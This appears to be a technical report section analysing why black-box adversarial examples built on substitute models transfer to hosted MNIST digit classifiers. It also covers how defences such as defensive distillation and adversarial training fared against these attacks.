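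For two neural networks, the average distance to the first model's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32, measured as straight-line distance between images. A change of about 2 is therefore enough, on average, to cross both boundaries, and the researchers' attacks used 5. A fast-gradient-sign change with $\epsilon = 0.3$ is longer, at 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 before clipping. This helps to explain why the minimal distortions of 2013 transferred so rarely, since they stopped just beyond the first model's boundary and often short of the second's. The main exception was the support vector machine. The gaps were much larger for examples crafted on it, which the researchers attribute to the way their version handles several classes.

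Different models' decision boundaries might lie close together because of the data. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues altered images without using a model. They trained classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, then shifted each image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The altered digits remained easy for a person to read, though some had a faint second digit in the background. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

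With all ten digits and a change of 0.3 per pixel, the size used against Amazon and Google, the same method reduced a linear model's accuracy to 2% and a convolutional network's to 66%. The substitute-based attack fooled Amazon's model, which was probably a logistic regression, 96.19% of the time. An attacker might have fooled it nearly as often by sorting the hundred seed digits by label, averaging each group and using the differences between the averages, although the averages would be rough with only about ten images per class. The papers on the hosted attacks don't include this comparison, which would show how much the substitute's gradients added.

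This closeness is not guaranteed. Tramèr and colleagues built a data set on which transfer failed. They gave two pixels in the centre of each 3 values with opposite signs, and the same two pixels in each 7 values with the same sign. A linear model cannot use these pixels to tell the digits apart, because neither predicts the class by itself. A quadratic model can multiply them together, and the sign of their product always identifies the class.

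On ordinary 3s and 7s, adversarial examples had transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. On the altered digits, an attacker could still fool the linear model with a standard gradient attack and the quadratic model by reversing the sign of the two centre pixels, but neither change fooled the other model. Two accurate models can therefore both be vulnerable without sharing the same weaknesses. However, the researchers altered the digits themselves, and they leave open whether any real data set has the same property.

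This experiment used models each trained on the true labels. A substitute trained on the target's labels should do better, since those labels move its boundary closer to the target's. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker who copies the target closely enough can always fool it in this way if it is vulnerable to a direct attack. In their example, the substitute would have to be able to multiply pixels, and the attacker would have to query images in which the clue and the rest of the digit indicate different classes. Jacobian-based augmentation might never produce such images, because it moves pixels by small steps in directions that already have a large effect on the substitute's output.

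### Gradient alignment and simpler substitutes

Demontis and colleagues turned the idea of shared gradients into a formula. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of a local model. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by about

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the target's own gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would achieve a cosine of 1. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker gets half the effect.

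The formula separates two causes that the gradient-sign test combines. The length of the target's gradient measures how fragile the target is, whatever model the attacker uses. The cosine measures how closely the local model's gradient aligns with the target's. It gives more weight to pixels where the gradients are large, so a few mismatched signs at unimportant pixels hardly matter. The formula is different for the fast gradient sign method because the attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, but the target's large derivatives still count for more than its small ones.

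The third factor is the stability of the local model. A very flexible model can have an irregular loss whose peaks would move if it were trained on different images. An attack that climbs such a peak may fool only the local model. Demontis and colleagues therefore expected simpler local models, which are kept from fitting every detail of their data, to produce adversarial examples that transfer better.

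They tested this with MNIST 8s and 9s, using 5,900 images to train each target and a different 5,900 to train each local model. They repeated the experiment ten times, with a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model. For every type, the simpler version was the better source of adversarial examples, and examples transferred better when the cosine between gradients was higher. Simpler models kept their advantage when the researchers trained them on 1,180 images, a fifth as many. A test on malicious Android apps gave broadly the same results.

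None of these attacks queried the target. The local models learned from real images with true labels. An attacker who already has about a thousand labelled digits may therefore gain little from the target's labels. Papernot's attacker has only a hundred unlabelled digits, and the target's labels make up for the missing data.

For substitute training, the theory predicts that more labels help only to the extent that they align the substitute's gradients with the target's, and that the attacker should prefer a simple substitute. The results against Amazon and Google only partly fit this, because logistic regression did better than the neural network at first but had lost its lead by 6,400 labels. However, Demontis and colleagues compare only simpler and more complex versions of the same type of model, and they warn that their measures of gradient size and stability cannot be used to rank one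 type against another. In their tests, a logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest target to fool.

The theory has other limits. Its straight-line approximation is doubtful when an attacker changes each pixel by 0.3. The attacker also cannot measure the cosine without the target's gradient, so the theory can help in choosing a substitute in advance but not in checking whether a particular one is good enough. It also doesn't explain where the alignment comes from.

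### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the source in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

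A feature that helps predict an image's label is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted small change to every image, and non-robust otherwise. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a network will learn a faint texture as readily as a pair of ears. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same faint patterns, and an attacker who changes those patterns will fool both.

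To show that the patterns predict the class, the researchers trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong. They slightly altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until an existing network classified it as some other class. They chose that class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was classified as a cat. Then they labeled each picture with its new class and trained a new network on the whole set.

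A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would misclassify nearly all ordinary test photographs. The new network got 43.7% of them right, more than four times the rate of random guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, so that the visible shapes predicted nothing, and 95.3% with normal training. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the assigned class.

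To connect this to transfer, the researchers trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures made with one network, a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network with that architecture. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit only the accidents of one network's training.

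Two objections limit the theory without refuting it. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version of the experiment, a small part of the accuracy came from robust features that had leaked into the alterations. The fixed-rule version avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. Ilyas and colleagues take this as support for their account of transfer, but accept that some adversarial examples must have other causes.

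People may notice some of these patterns but ignore them when they name what a picture shows. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and they did well above chance on most of the images. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) is a direct reply to Ilyas's. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has separate dimensions for.

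The theory of shared features comes closest to explaining why a target's labels could be enough to train a substitute whose adversarial examples fool the target. In the mislabelled data, each wrong label was the one the original network assigned to the altered picture. The new network was in effect training on another model's labels, and it learned that model's faint patterns from them. But the researchers used the original network's gradients to make the pictures, and they had a full training set to alter. Papernot's attacker has neither, and must hope that steps along the substitute's gradients happen to change patterns to which the target responds. Real seed images should help because they already contain such patterns, and Gaussian noise should not, which agrees with the failure of the substitutes trained on noise.

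If models share features that belong to particular classes, they should also tend to make the same mistakes. The evidence on this is mixed. Goodfellow's softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network a little over half the time. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Liu and colleagues found that examples meant to produce one particular wrong label transferred much less well than those meant to produce any error. MetaMind's answers drifted towards 4 and 8, which looks more like a general breakdown than the result of shared features for those digits. The researchers who attacked the hosted models could have tested this directly, since they had the substitute's wrong label and the target's for every altered digit, but they did not publish how often the two matched.

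## Why so few queries were enough

A substitute trained on 800 labels was enough to make Amazon's classifier misclassify 96.19% of the altered digits. Amazon had trained the classifier on 50,000 images, and a softmax regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, or almost ten for each label the attacker received.

Several explanations could hold at once. Fooling a model may take much less information than copying it, and the attack may work even if the substitute gets many gradient signs wrong. The hosted models may also have been simple. The researchers allowed large changes to every pixel, and the seeds were real digits. They varied some of these factors but not others, and never measured how much the queries added to what the seeds provided.

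### What 800 labels can tell an attacker

A label that names one of ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The whole query budget therefore carries at most

$$800 \times \log_2 10 \approx 2{,}660 \text{ bits},$$

which is about a third of a bit for each of the 7,850 parameters. From the labels alone, the attacker could not even learn whether each weight was positive or negative.

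The real amount of information is smaller, because a label is informative only to the extent that the attacker could not predict it. Suppose the substitute already predicts 80% of the target's labels and, when it is wrong, the other nine labels are equally likely. Each label then carries 1.36 bits on average, and 800 labels carry about 1,090 bits.

Tramèr's group used an average of 108,200 label queries to recover small networks. Papernot and colleagues needed only 2,000 to train substitutes with over 100,000 parameters, because those parameters did not have to match the target classifier's.

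The 2,000 labels carry at most about 6,640 bits, or roughly a fifteenth of a bit per parameter of the substitute, so they cannot have determined those parameters. The architecture, starting values and training algorithm mostly determined them, and many other networks would have fitted the same labels. The attacker only wants to know which changes to an image will raise the target's loss, so this is a less serious problem than it would be for someone who wanted a copy of the target.

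For a softmax regression, that is a small part of what the parameters contain. If $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, $O_k(x)$ the probability of that class and $y$ the correct digit, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} O_k(x)\,(w_k - w_y).$$

When one wrong class $k$ is much more probable than the other wrong classes, the signs of this gradient are the signs of $w_k - w_y$. They are the same for every image of digit $y$ whose most probable wrong class is $k$. An attacker who has found one good direction for each of the ten digits can therefore alter any number of images without further queries. This saves the most queries when the target is linear, because the directions for a neural network change from image to image.

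### Getting many of the gradient signs wrong

The linear example from the start of the report shows how accurate the signs need to be. The model has 784 weights with an average size of 0.05, and the attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon = 0.3$. If a share $s$ of the signs is right, the score moves by

$$0.3 \times 0.05 \times 784 \times (2s - 1) \approx 11.8\,(2s-1).$$

The shift is 11.8 if every sign is right but 2.4 if only 60% are, because the wrong 40% cancel two thirds of the effect of the others. Guessing at random would get about half the signs right and usually move the score by only about 0.4 in either direction.

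The calculation assumes that mistakes are as common on large weights as on small ones, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose half the weights have size 0.09 and half have size 0.01, so the average is still 0.05. If 60% of the signs are right and all the mistakes fall on small weights, the score moves by 9.9. If all the mistakes fall on large weights, the score moves by 5.2 in the wrong direction, and the attack makes the image easier to classify.

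For digits, the substitute's sign mistakes seem more likely to fall on small weights. Some pixels near the edge are blank in every training image, so training does not push the target's weights for those pixels in any particular direction, and the substitute cannot learn the signs of those weights. The pixels that best separate one digit from another should have large weights in both models. Papernot and colleagues published maps of gradient signs that fit this explanation, with the substitute agreeing with the target most often in the middle of the image. But they did not publish the overall share of matching signs, or a share weighted by the size of the target's gradient.

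A shift of 2.4 would change the answer for an image with a score of −2 but not for one with a score of −5. For the second image, the attacker needs a higher share of correct signs or a larger $\epsilon$. The table shows how the two trade off.

The last column gives a theoretical minimum for the information needed. If the 784 signs have no pattern and are equally likely to be plus or minus, information theory says that getting a share $s$ of them right takes at least about

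$$784\,\big[\,1 + s\log_2 s + (1-s)\log_2(1-s)\,\big] \text{ bits}.$$

This is zero when half the signs are right and 784 when all of them are.

| Change per pixel, $\epsilon$ | Shift if every sign is right | Correct signs needed for a shift of 5 | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8 | 75.5% | 154 bits |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 71.3% | 106 bits |
| 0.4 | 15.7 | 65.9% | 59 bits |
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 62.8% | 37 bits |

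Specifying ten such directions, one for each digit, takes at least about 1,060 bits at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Getting every sign right would take 7,840. The 800 labels carry at most 2,660 bits, so they could not have determined all the signs, but they could in principle have determined enough of them.

The weights in this illustration are invented. Labels are an inefficient way to learn the signs of weights, so a real attacker needs more labels than the minimum. But neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to have weights of the same sign, and the seed images help the attacker find such patterns without any queries, which leaves less to learn from the labels.

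### The size of the change to each pixel

In the table, doubling $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the information needed to about a quarter, so an attacker who changes the image more can use a cruder substitute.

Papernot and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind on an MNIST network they had trained. Of the images altered using their best substitute, 22.35% fooled the network at $\epsilon = 0.25$, 75.74% at 0.4 and 85.22% at 0.5. The gain of more than nine points between 0.4 and 0.5 is hard to reconcile with their view that raising $\epsilon$ above 0.4 hardly helps, although the two rates may come from different runs.

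These are large changes for images whose pixels are mostly either blank or full ink. An attacker who brightens every blank pixel and darkens every inked one by $\epsilon$ reduces the contrast between them from 1 to $1 - 2\epsilon$. The contrast falls to 0.4 at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and to zero at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where every digit becomes the same uniform grey. The fast gradient sign method doesn't choose its changes this way, so its images at 0.5 usually still show something of the digit, but a limit of 0.5 no longer guarantees that the digit is readable.

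A larger $\epsilon$ also made extra labels less useful. When the researchers ran more rounds of augmentation against their own target, the transfer rate rose by 3% to 9% for values of $\epsilon$ up to 0.3. At 0.4 and above, it fell by less than 1%. They do not say which rounds they compared, but the pattern matches the prediction from the linear example. More accurate gradient signs help when each pixel can move only a little, but they add almost nothing once $\epsilon$ is large enough for rough signs to move the score far enough.

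The choice of substitute also mattered less at large $\epsilon$. Excluding the one substitute with the same architecture as the target, transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 65.95% at $\epsilon = 0.4$. As $\epsilon$ increased further, the rates levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%.

The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google did well at $\epsilon = 0.3$, so the size of the change doesn't fully explain why so few queries were enough. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits at that value, more than the researchers' own network did at 0.4, which suggests that MetaMind's model was easier to fool. The published results for Amazon and Google cover only $\epsilon = 0.3$, so they don't show how many queries an attacker would have needed to fool those models with fainter changes.

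### Targets that were easy to learn

With a logistic-regression substitute, increasing the number of queries to Amazon's model from 800 to 6,400 raised the misclassification rate only from 96.19% to 96.43%, the clearest sign that the model was easy to learn.

The two papers differ on when such substitutes stop improving. In the companion paper, Papernot and colleagues report that plain logistic-regression substitutes reached their best agreement with the target after four rounds, or 1,600 queries. The 2017 paper gives three rounds and 800 queries, which may refer to substitutes trained with sign flips and sampling, since the passage describes that version of the method. Both figures are for agreement on ordinary digits, not the transfer rate, but in both cases agreement stopped improving early.

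Neural-network substitutes, by contrast, gained about 9 points against Amazon's model and almost 13 against Google's when the number of queries rose from 800 to 6,400. The claim that 800 queries were enough is therefore strongest for a logistic regression substitute used against what was probably another logistic regression. No published result shows how well a substitute trained on 800 labels would have worked against MetaMind's deep network.

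A linear model is easy to learn partly because it applies the same weights to every image. Jacobian-based augmentation produces many images unlike any digit a person would write, but a softmax regression still classifies them with the weights it uses for real digits.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* uses a small example to show why this matters. A classifier divides a plane along a straight line through the origin, and only the middle section of the plane contains realistic inputs. An attacker can find the line's slope from just two points, whether they lie in the middle section or near the edges. If the boundary changes direction near each edge, the attacker must learn five numbers, which takes at least six points. Two more bends on each side raise this to nine numbers and at least ten points. The boundary within the realistic section is the same in every case, but an attacker who doesn't know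 where that section lies must learn the rest of the boundary too.

The paper that gives that example also tests the idea on real models. Each model was altered to give consistent but wrong answers to inputs on which it had low confidence, which tend to be unrealistic. Extra queries then became much less useful to attackers who had little realistic data, and some ended up with a worse copy than they would have had without those queries. Amazon's model was not altered in this way, so the synthetic digits may have been nearly as informative to the attacker as real ones would have been.

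In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) used the same type of attack on MNIST with far more queries but had less success. Their targets were generative classifiers, which learn what images of each digit look like and choose the digit that best accounts for a new image, whereas the usual kind learns only to tell the digits apart.

The attacker started with 2,000 test images and ran six rounds, which Li and colleagues count as 64,000 queries, 80 times the smallest budget used against Amazon. The substitute classified about 96% of test digits correctly, versus about 81% for the better of the two MetaMind substitutes. The researchers then altered digits with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one large one. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the four generative classifiers still labelled 56%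 to 69% of the altered digits correctly.

When the attacker could differentiate these models directly, their accuracy fell to between 6% and 31%. It fell to between 49% and 53% when the attacker trained a substitute on the target's own training data and its full probabilities. Attackers with better information about the model lowered accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points more than attackers using a substitute trained on labels alone, even when the substitute had 64,000 of them.

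The comparison with the hosted models is loose. The small steps of projected gradient descent can overfit an image to the substitute, which may make it transfer less well than an image from the one-step method. The augmentation rule that Li and colleagues print also omits the sign function, so it moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative. These derivatives are close to zero where a substitute is already confident, so if their program followed the printed rule, many of the new images would have been near copies of the old ones. Still, the result is good evidence against treating 800 queries as the number usually needed to fool a digit classifier.

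### What the seed images contributed

The hundred seeds already showed which pixels were usually blank, how thick the strokes were and how the digits were centred, so the attacker did not have to discover what a digit looks like. The query count does not account for this information.

Gaussian noise unsurprisingly failed as a source of queries, since very few of all possible images are realistic. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* estimates the chance that a random image is realistic enough to be a useful query at 0.00001% for models trained on CIFAR-10. At that rate, an attacker would need about ten million random images to get one useful query.

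An attacker can learn a surprising amount about gradient signs from a few real images. If a pixel is, on average, half a standard deviation brighter in 7s than in 3s, an attacker who compares its average brightness across ten images of each digit will correctly find it brighter in the 7s about 87% of the time, assuming brightness is normally distributed. If the averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the comparison is right about 67% of the time. Eighty real images of each digit would raise that to about 90%.

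The labelled seeds alone could therefore give an attacker many of the right signs, if the target's weights mostly follow the differences between class averages. An attack by Tramèr's group that used only those differences suggests that this is true of linear models. The synthetic images are less useful than the same number of real ones because each closely resembles a seed.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, which Papernot co-wrote, measured the value of realistic data directly. Its simplest attacker starts with a random part of the target's training set, gets the target to label it, and trains a copy on those labels. On CIFAR-10, where the target was 95.54% accurate, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy when the attacker had a tenth of the training images and 92.09% when the attacker had half.

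Realistic data mattered more than the method of choosing queries. Other attackers added queries from elsewhere, such as photographs from a different collection or random images, until their total matched the number of training images. This improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker who had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for one who had half of it.

An attacker with no realistic data could still succeed, but only by making a very large number of queries. The study's example is an attack that trains a second network to generate images for which the copy and the target give different outputs. It used 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, 400 times the number of images in the training set.

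These experiments measured the copy's accuracy on the target's task, not how often its adversarial examples fooled the target. The targets were also large modern networks, and in most of the tests they returned full probabilities. The results make it plausible that the hundred seeds were important to the 2016 attacks, but a copy with poor accuracy might still produce adversarial examples that fool the target.

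### Whether a better substitute fools the target more often

Papernot and colleagues write that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability". If they are right, that would help explain why so few queries were enough, since an attacker could stop long before the substitute became accurate.

The claim that a substitute's accuracy is unrelated to how well its adversarial examples transfer is based on the traffic-sign experiment, in which the least accurate of three substitutes did at least as well as the other two. The results with hand-drawn digits against MetaMind also support the claim. But three models with only two different levels of accuracy are too few to establish that.

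The same paper has more data on this question from another experiment. The researchers trained nine different substitutes for their own MNIST target, which had the same design as substitute A. They trained each one from 150 seeds with six rounds of augmentation. The table gives each substitute's accuracy on ordinary digits and its transfer rate at $\epsilon = 0.4$.

| Substitute | Convolutional layers (filters) | Fully connected layers (units) | Accuracy | Transfer rate |
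|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| G | 32, 64 | none | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| L | 32 | 1,000, 200 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 71.25% | 43.48% |
| K | none | 1,000, 500, 200 | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | none | 1,000, 200 | 68.99% | 47.03% |

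The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.88, where 1 would mean that all nine points lay on a rising straight line. It is still about 0.81 without substitute A. At face value, these figures contradict the researchers' claim.

Architecture complicates the comparison, however. The three substitutes without convolutional layers have the lowest accuracy and the lowest transfer rates. Such networks are less suited to images and less like the target, and either difference could explain why their adversarial examples transferred poorly. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is about −0.26 among the five substitutes that have convolutional layers but are not copies of the target, and close to zero among the three without convolutional layers. The groups are too small for either figure to mean much, but the strong overall correlation comes almost entirely from differences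 between them.

The traffic-sign comparison avoids part of this problem because two of its substitutes had the same layers but different numbers of seeds. Together, the experiments suggest that accuracy is a poor guide for comparing substitutes of the same design, and that the choice of design can matter a good deal.

Transfer rates across the nine substitute architectures ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, although the differences shrink at larger values of $\epsilon$. That range is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the effect of architecture as limited. An attacker could not have used early accuracy to pick the best architecture. After two rounds, substitute A classified only 30.50% of the digits correctly, the lowest of the nine. Four rounds later it had the highest accuracy and the highest transfer rate.

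### Separating the effect of the queries

The attacks on the hosted models combined a large change to every pixel, a set of real digits and the target's answers to synthetic queries, each of which could cause errors. To find out what the queries contributed, the researchers would have needed to compare their results with attacks that left out at least one of these.

The simplest comparison is random sign noise of the same size. On a blank background, clipping would leave about half the pixels unchanged and the noise would brighten the rest by 0.3. The resulting grey haze could cause errors even though the substitute wasn't used to make it. Papernot and colleagues generated random sign matrices, but only as a baseline for testing whether gradient signs matched, and they report no error rates for images altered with these matrices.

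A second comparison would use a substitute trained on the labelled seeds alone, which takes only 100 queries. Papernot and colleagues report the accuracy of such substitutes for MetaMind, but not their transfer rates. If adversarial examples made with a seed-only substitute, trained until it stopped improving, fooled Amazon's model 90% of the time, the other 700 queries would have added very little.

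The third is a digit classifier trained independently, with true labels and no queries to the target. The companion paper comes close to this. Papernot and colleagues trained logistic regressions on separate images, and adversarial examples made for one fooled the others more than 94% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The best logistic-regression substitute for Amazon's model, trained using up to 6,400 queries, reached 96.43%. The targets were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the queries raised the success rate against Amazon's model little, if at all, above what an independently trained classifier would have achieved.

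In the same experiment, images made on one neural network fooled another at least 49% of the time, compared with the 84.24% that the substitute achieved against MetaMind. Training the substitute on MetaMind's labels may explain the difference, but it could also be that some pairs of networks did much better than 49%, or that MetaMind's model was more fragile than the networks in that experiment. Testing images made on an independently trained network against MetaMind's classifier would have settled the question.

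*Beyond Labeling Oracles* trained copies on the same images with three kinds of label: the target's full probabilities, the target's labels alone, and the true labels. All three kinds of copy were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. With enough realistic images, the target was useful mainly because it saved the attacker the work of labelling them. Someone who wants adversarial examples might gain more from the target's labels, which also reveal where the target makes mistakes, but the study did not test this.

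An independent model needs thousands of labelled digits, which the attacker does not have under the threat model. In practice, anyone can download MNIST, so an attacker could probably have fooled Amazon's digit classifier almost as often without any training queries. The 800 labels would be far more useful against a classifier for which no public data exist, if the attacker could still find a hundred realistic inputs to start from.

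## Defences: hidden gradients, adversarial training and query monitoring

A company that hosts a classifier can train it to be harder to fool, or it can watch for suspicious inputs and reject them. Papernot and colleagues tested two defences of the first kind, adversarial training and defensive distillation, because these had the best record at the time. Both had done well against attackers who computed gradients on the defended model, but an attacker with a substitute doesn't need those gradients.

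### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Inputs that fool the model still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient. This differs from robustness around an image, which means that no permitted change to the image alters the label the model gives it.

A classifier with a single pixel is enough to show the difference. Let $x$ be the pixel's brightness, and suppose the classifier answers "blank" below 0.5 and "ink" from 0.5 upwards. One version computes the probability of "ink" with a smooth curve:

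$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(x - 0.5)}}$$

At $x = 0.4$, the probability is 0.27 and the slope is about 2, so an attacker who follows the gradient brightens the pixel. Raising the brightness by $\epsilon = 0.15$ to 0.55 changes the answer to "ink".

A second version gives "ink" a probability of 0 everywhere below 0.5 and 1 everywhere above. Its slope at 0.4 is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the pixel unchanged and the classifier seems robust. But it still labels 0.55 as "ink". The two versions give every input the same label, so the second is just as easy to fool for anyone who knows to increase the pixel's value. A classifier that was robust at 0.4 would have to keep the label "blank" up to 0.55.

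Now suppose the attacker queries the flat version at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, gets the labels "blank", "blank", "ink" and "ink", and fits a smooth curve to them. The curve rises between 0.4 and 0.6, so its slope at 0.4 again shows that the attacker should brighten the pixel. The smooth version would have returned the same labels and led to the same curve. With 784 pixels, the attacker has far more to learn and may not learn it from a few hundred labels, but masking the gradients doesn't make those labels less informative.

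A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradients, so for their transfer experiments Papernot and colleagues attacked a smoothed version that averages the labels of all the training images, giving the closest ones the most weight. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that developers may also accidentally mask a model's gradients by removing them, shrinking them or adding noise to them, and then mistake the failure of gradient-based attacks for robustness.

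### Defensive distillation

Papernot and McDaniel had themselves helped to devise defensive distillation. The defender trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. Both networks divide their class scores $z_j$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

After training, the defender sets $T$ back to 1. Suppose that training at $T = 100$ has given the right class a score 500 points above the next-highest class. Dividing by 100 reduces the gap to 5, which makes the right class about 148 times as probable as the second class. With $T = 1$, the ratio becomes $e^{500}$. A computer working in single precision rounds the second class's probability to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero.

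Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which score is largest. Resetting the temperature therefore leaves every label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot detect the reset.

Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST networks, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, because none of the hosted services offered distillation. Distillation stopped the fast gradient sign method when they applied it directly to these networks, but adversarial examples made on a substitute fooled them at all three temperatures.

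"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" suggests that distillation works by reducing the gradients near the training images, and that the substitute escapes this because nobody has distilled it. The second point is convincing, but the first is incomplete, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, and a tiny derivative has the same sign as a large one. Attacking the distilled model directly should fail only where the computer rounds the derivatives to zero or where rounding errors are larger than the derivatives. At a temperature of 5, a gap of 5 between the two highest scaled logits during training becomes a gap of 25 when the temperature is reset to 1. The second class then has a probability of about $10^{-11}$, which single precision can still represent. The paper doesn't report how often the gradients were exactly zero.

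### Retraining the Google model

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to a model's training data. Papernot and colleagues tried a rough version on Google's service by adding the images from their earlier attack to the MNIST training set and having Google train a new classifier. They then attacked this classifier using a new neural-network substitute and plain augmentation.

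The retrained classifier was 91.25% accurate on ordinary digits, slightly below the original's 92%. It misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial images after three rounds and 100% after six, compared with 84.50% and 97.17% for the original classifier when attacked with the same kind of substitute. These are single runs, and differences of a few points may be chance, but there is no sign that retraining helped.

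A misclassification rate of 100% is worse than guessing, so Google's retrained model must have been using something in the images that consistently led it to a wrong digit.

The researchers think adversarial training most likely failed because Google's model was shallow. Their procedure was also a weak form of the defence. Adversarial training normally makes new examples against the current model after every batch. Google's interface did not allow this, so the researchers used a fixed set of images, which teaches a model to resist only the attack that produced them.

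### Adversarial training at two sizes

To test the full procedure, Papernot and colleagues trained two MNIST targets of their own, adding new fast-gradient-sign examples after every batch. These examples changed each pixel by 0.15 for one target and by 0.3 for the other. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that fooled each target. In every case, the substitute misclassified over 93% of the examples made on it.

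| Training $\epsilon$ | Attack $\epsilon$ | Examples made on the substitute | Examples made on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 38.54% | 10.12% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 71.25% | 43.29% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31% | 0.91% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.30% | 29.56% |

The researchers conclude that making a model robust to "small and infinitesimal perturbations" only masks its gradients, so an attacker can still succeed by using a substitute. They conclude that making it robust to "larger and finite perturbations" does prevent the attack, and recommend that future work focus on these.

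The figures partly support this. For the target trained at 0.15, examples made on the substitute had a success rate about 28 percentage points higher than examples made on the target itself, at both attack sizes. An attacker who can differentiate the target should do at least as well as one who can't, so the target's gradients must have been misleading. For the target trained at 0.3, the two rates were nearly equal at an attack size of 0.3, but examples made on the target did much better at 0.4.

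But a change of 0.15 is 15% of the brightness range, which is not infinitesimal. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers attacked the first target with changes at least twice as large as those it had trained on, and the second with changes of the same size or a third larger. Part of the 38.54% may therefore come from using larger changes than the target had trained on. The table doesn't include an attack at 0.15 on the target trained at 0.15, which would have separated the two explanations.

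The table also lacks an undefended target. In the researchers' earlier tests on an undefended MNIST network, their best substitute had a transfer rate of 75.74% at $\epsilon = 0.4$. If the two experiments are comparable, training at 0.15 lowered that rate only slightly, to 71.25%, while training at 0.3 lowered it to 10.30%.

### When training distorts the gradients

Papernot, Goodfellow and McDaniel soon helped to qualify this conclusion. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, with those three among the co-authors, explain how a model can pass this kind of training without becoming robust. The training rewards a low loss on examples made with the model's own gradient. A model can achieve that by resisting every permitted change. It can also bend its loss surface near the training images, so that the gradient leads to a harmless change while damaging ones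 remain within reach:

$$L\big(x_{\text{one step}}\big) \ll \max_{\lVert x^* - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x^*)$$

The left side is the loss on the one-step example, and the right side is the worst loss that any permitted change could cause.

They trained five designs of MNIST network on fast-gradient-sign examples with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the larger of the two sizes in the 2017 test. They attacked each network directly, directly after a small random step away from the image, and with examples transferred from undefended networks. The table gives the error rates at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

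| Defended network | Direct attack | Direct, after a random step | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional, with input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D, fully connected | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Transferred examples fooled four of the five networks more often than the direct attack did, even though the image changes used in training were large and finite. Network C misclassified almost eight times as many transferred images as direct ones. The exception used input dropout, ignoring a random fifth of the pixels at each training step. Tramèr and colleagues think this varied the examples enough to prevent the distortion.

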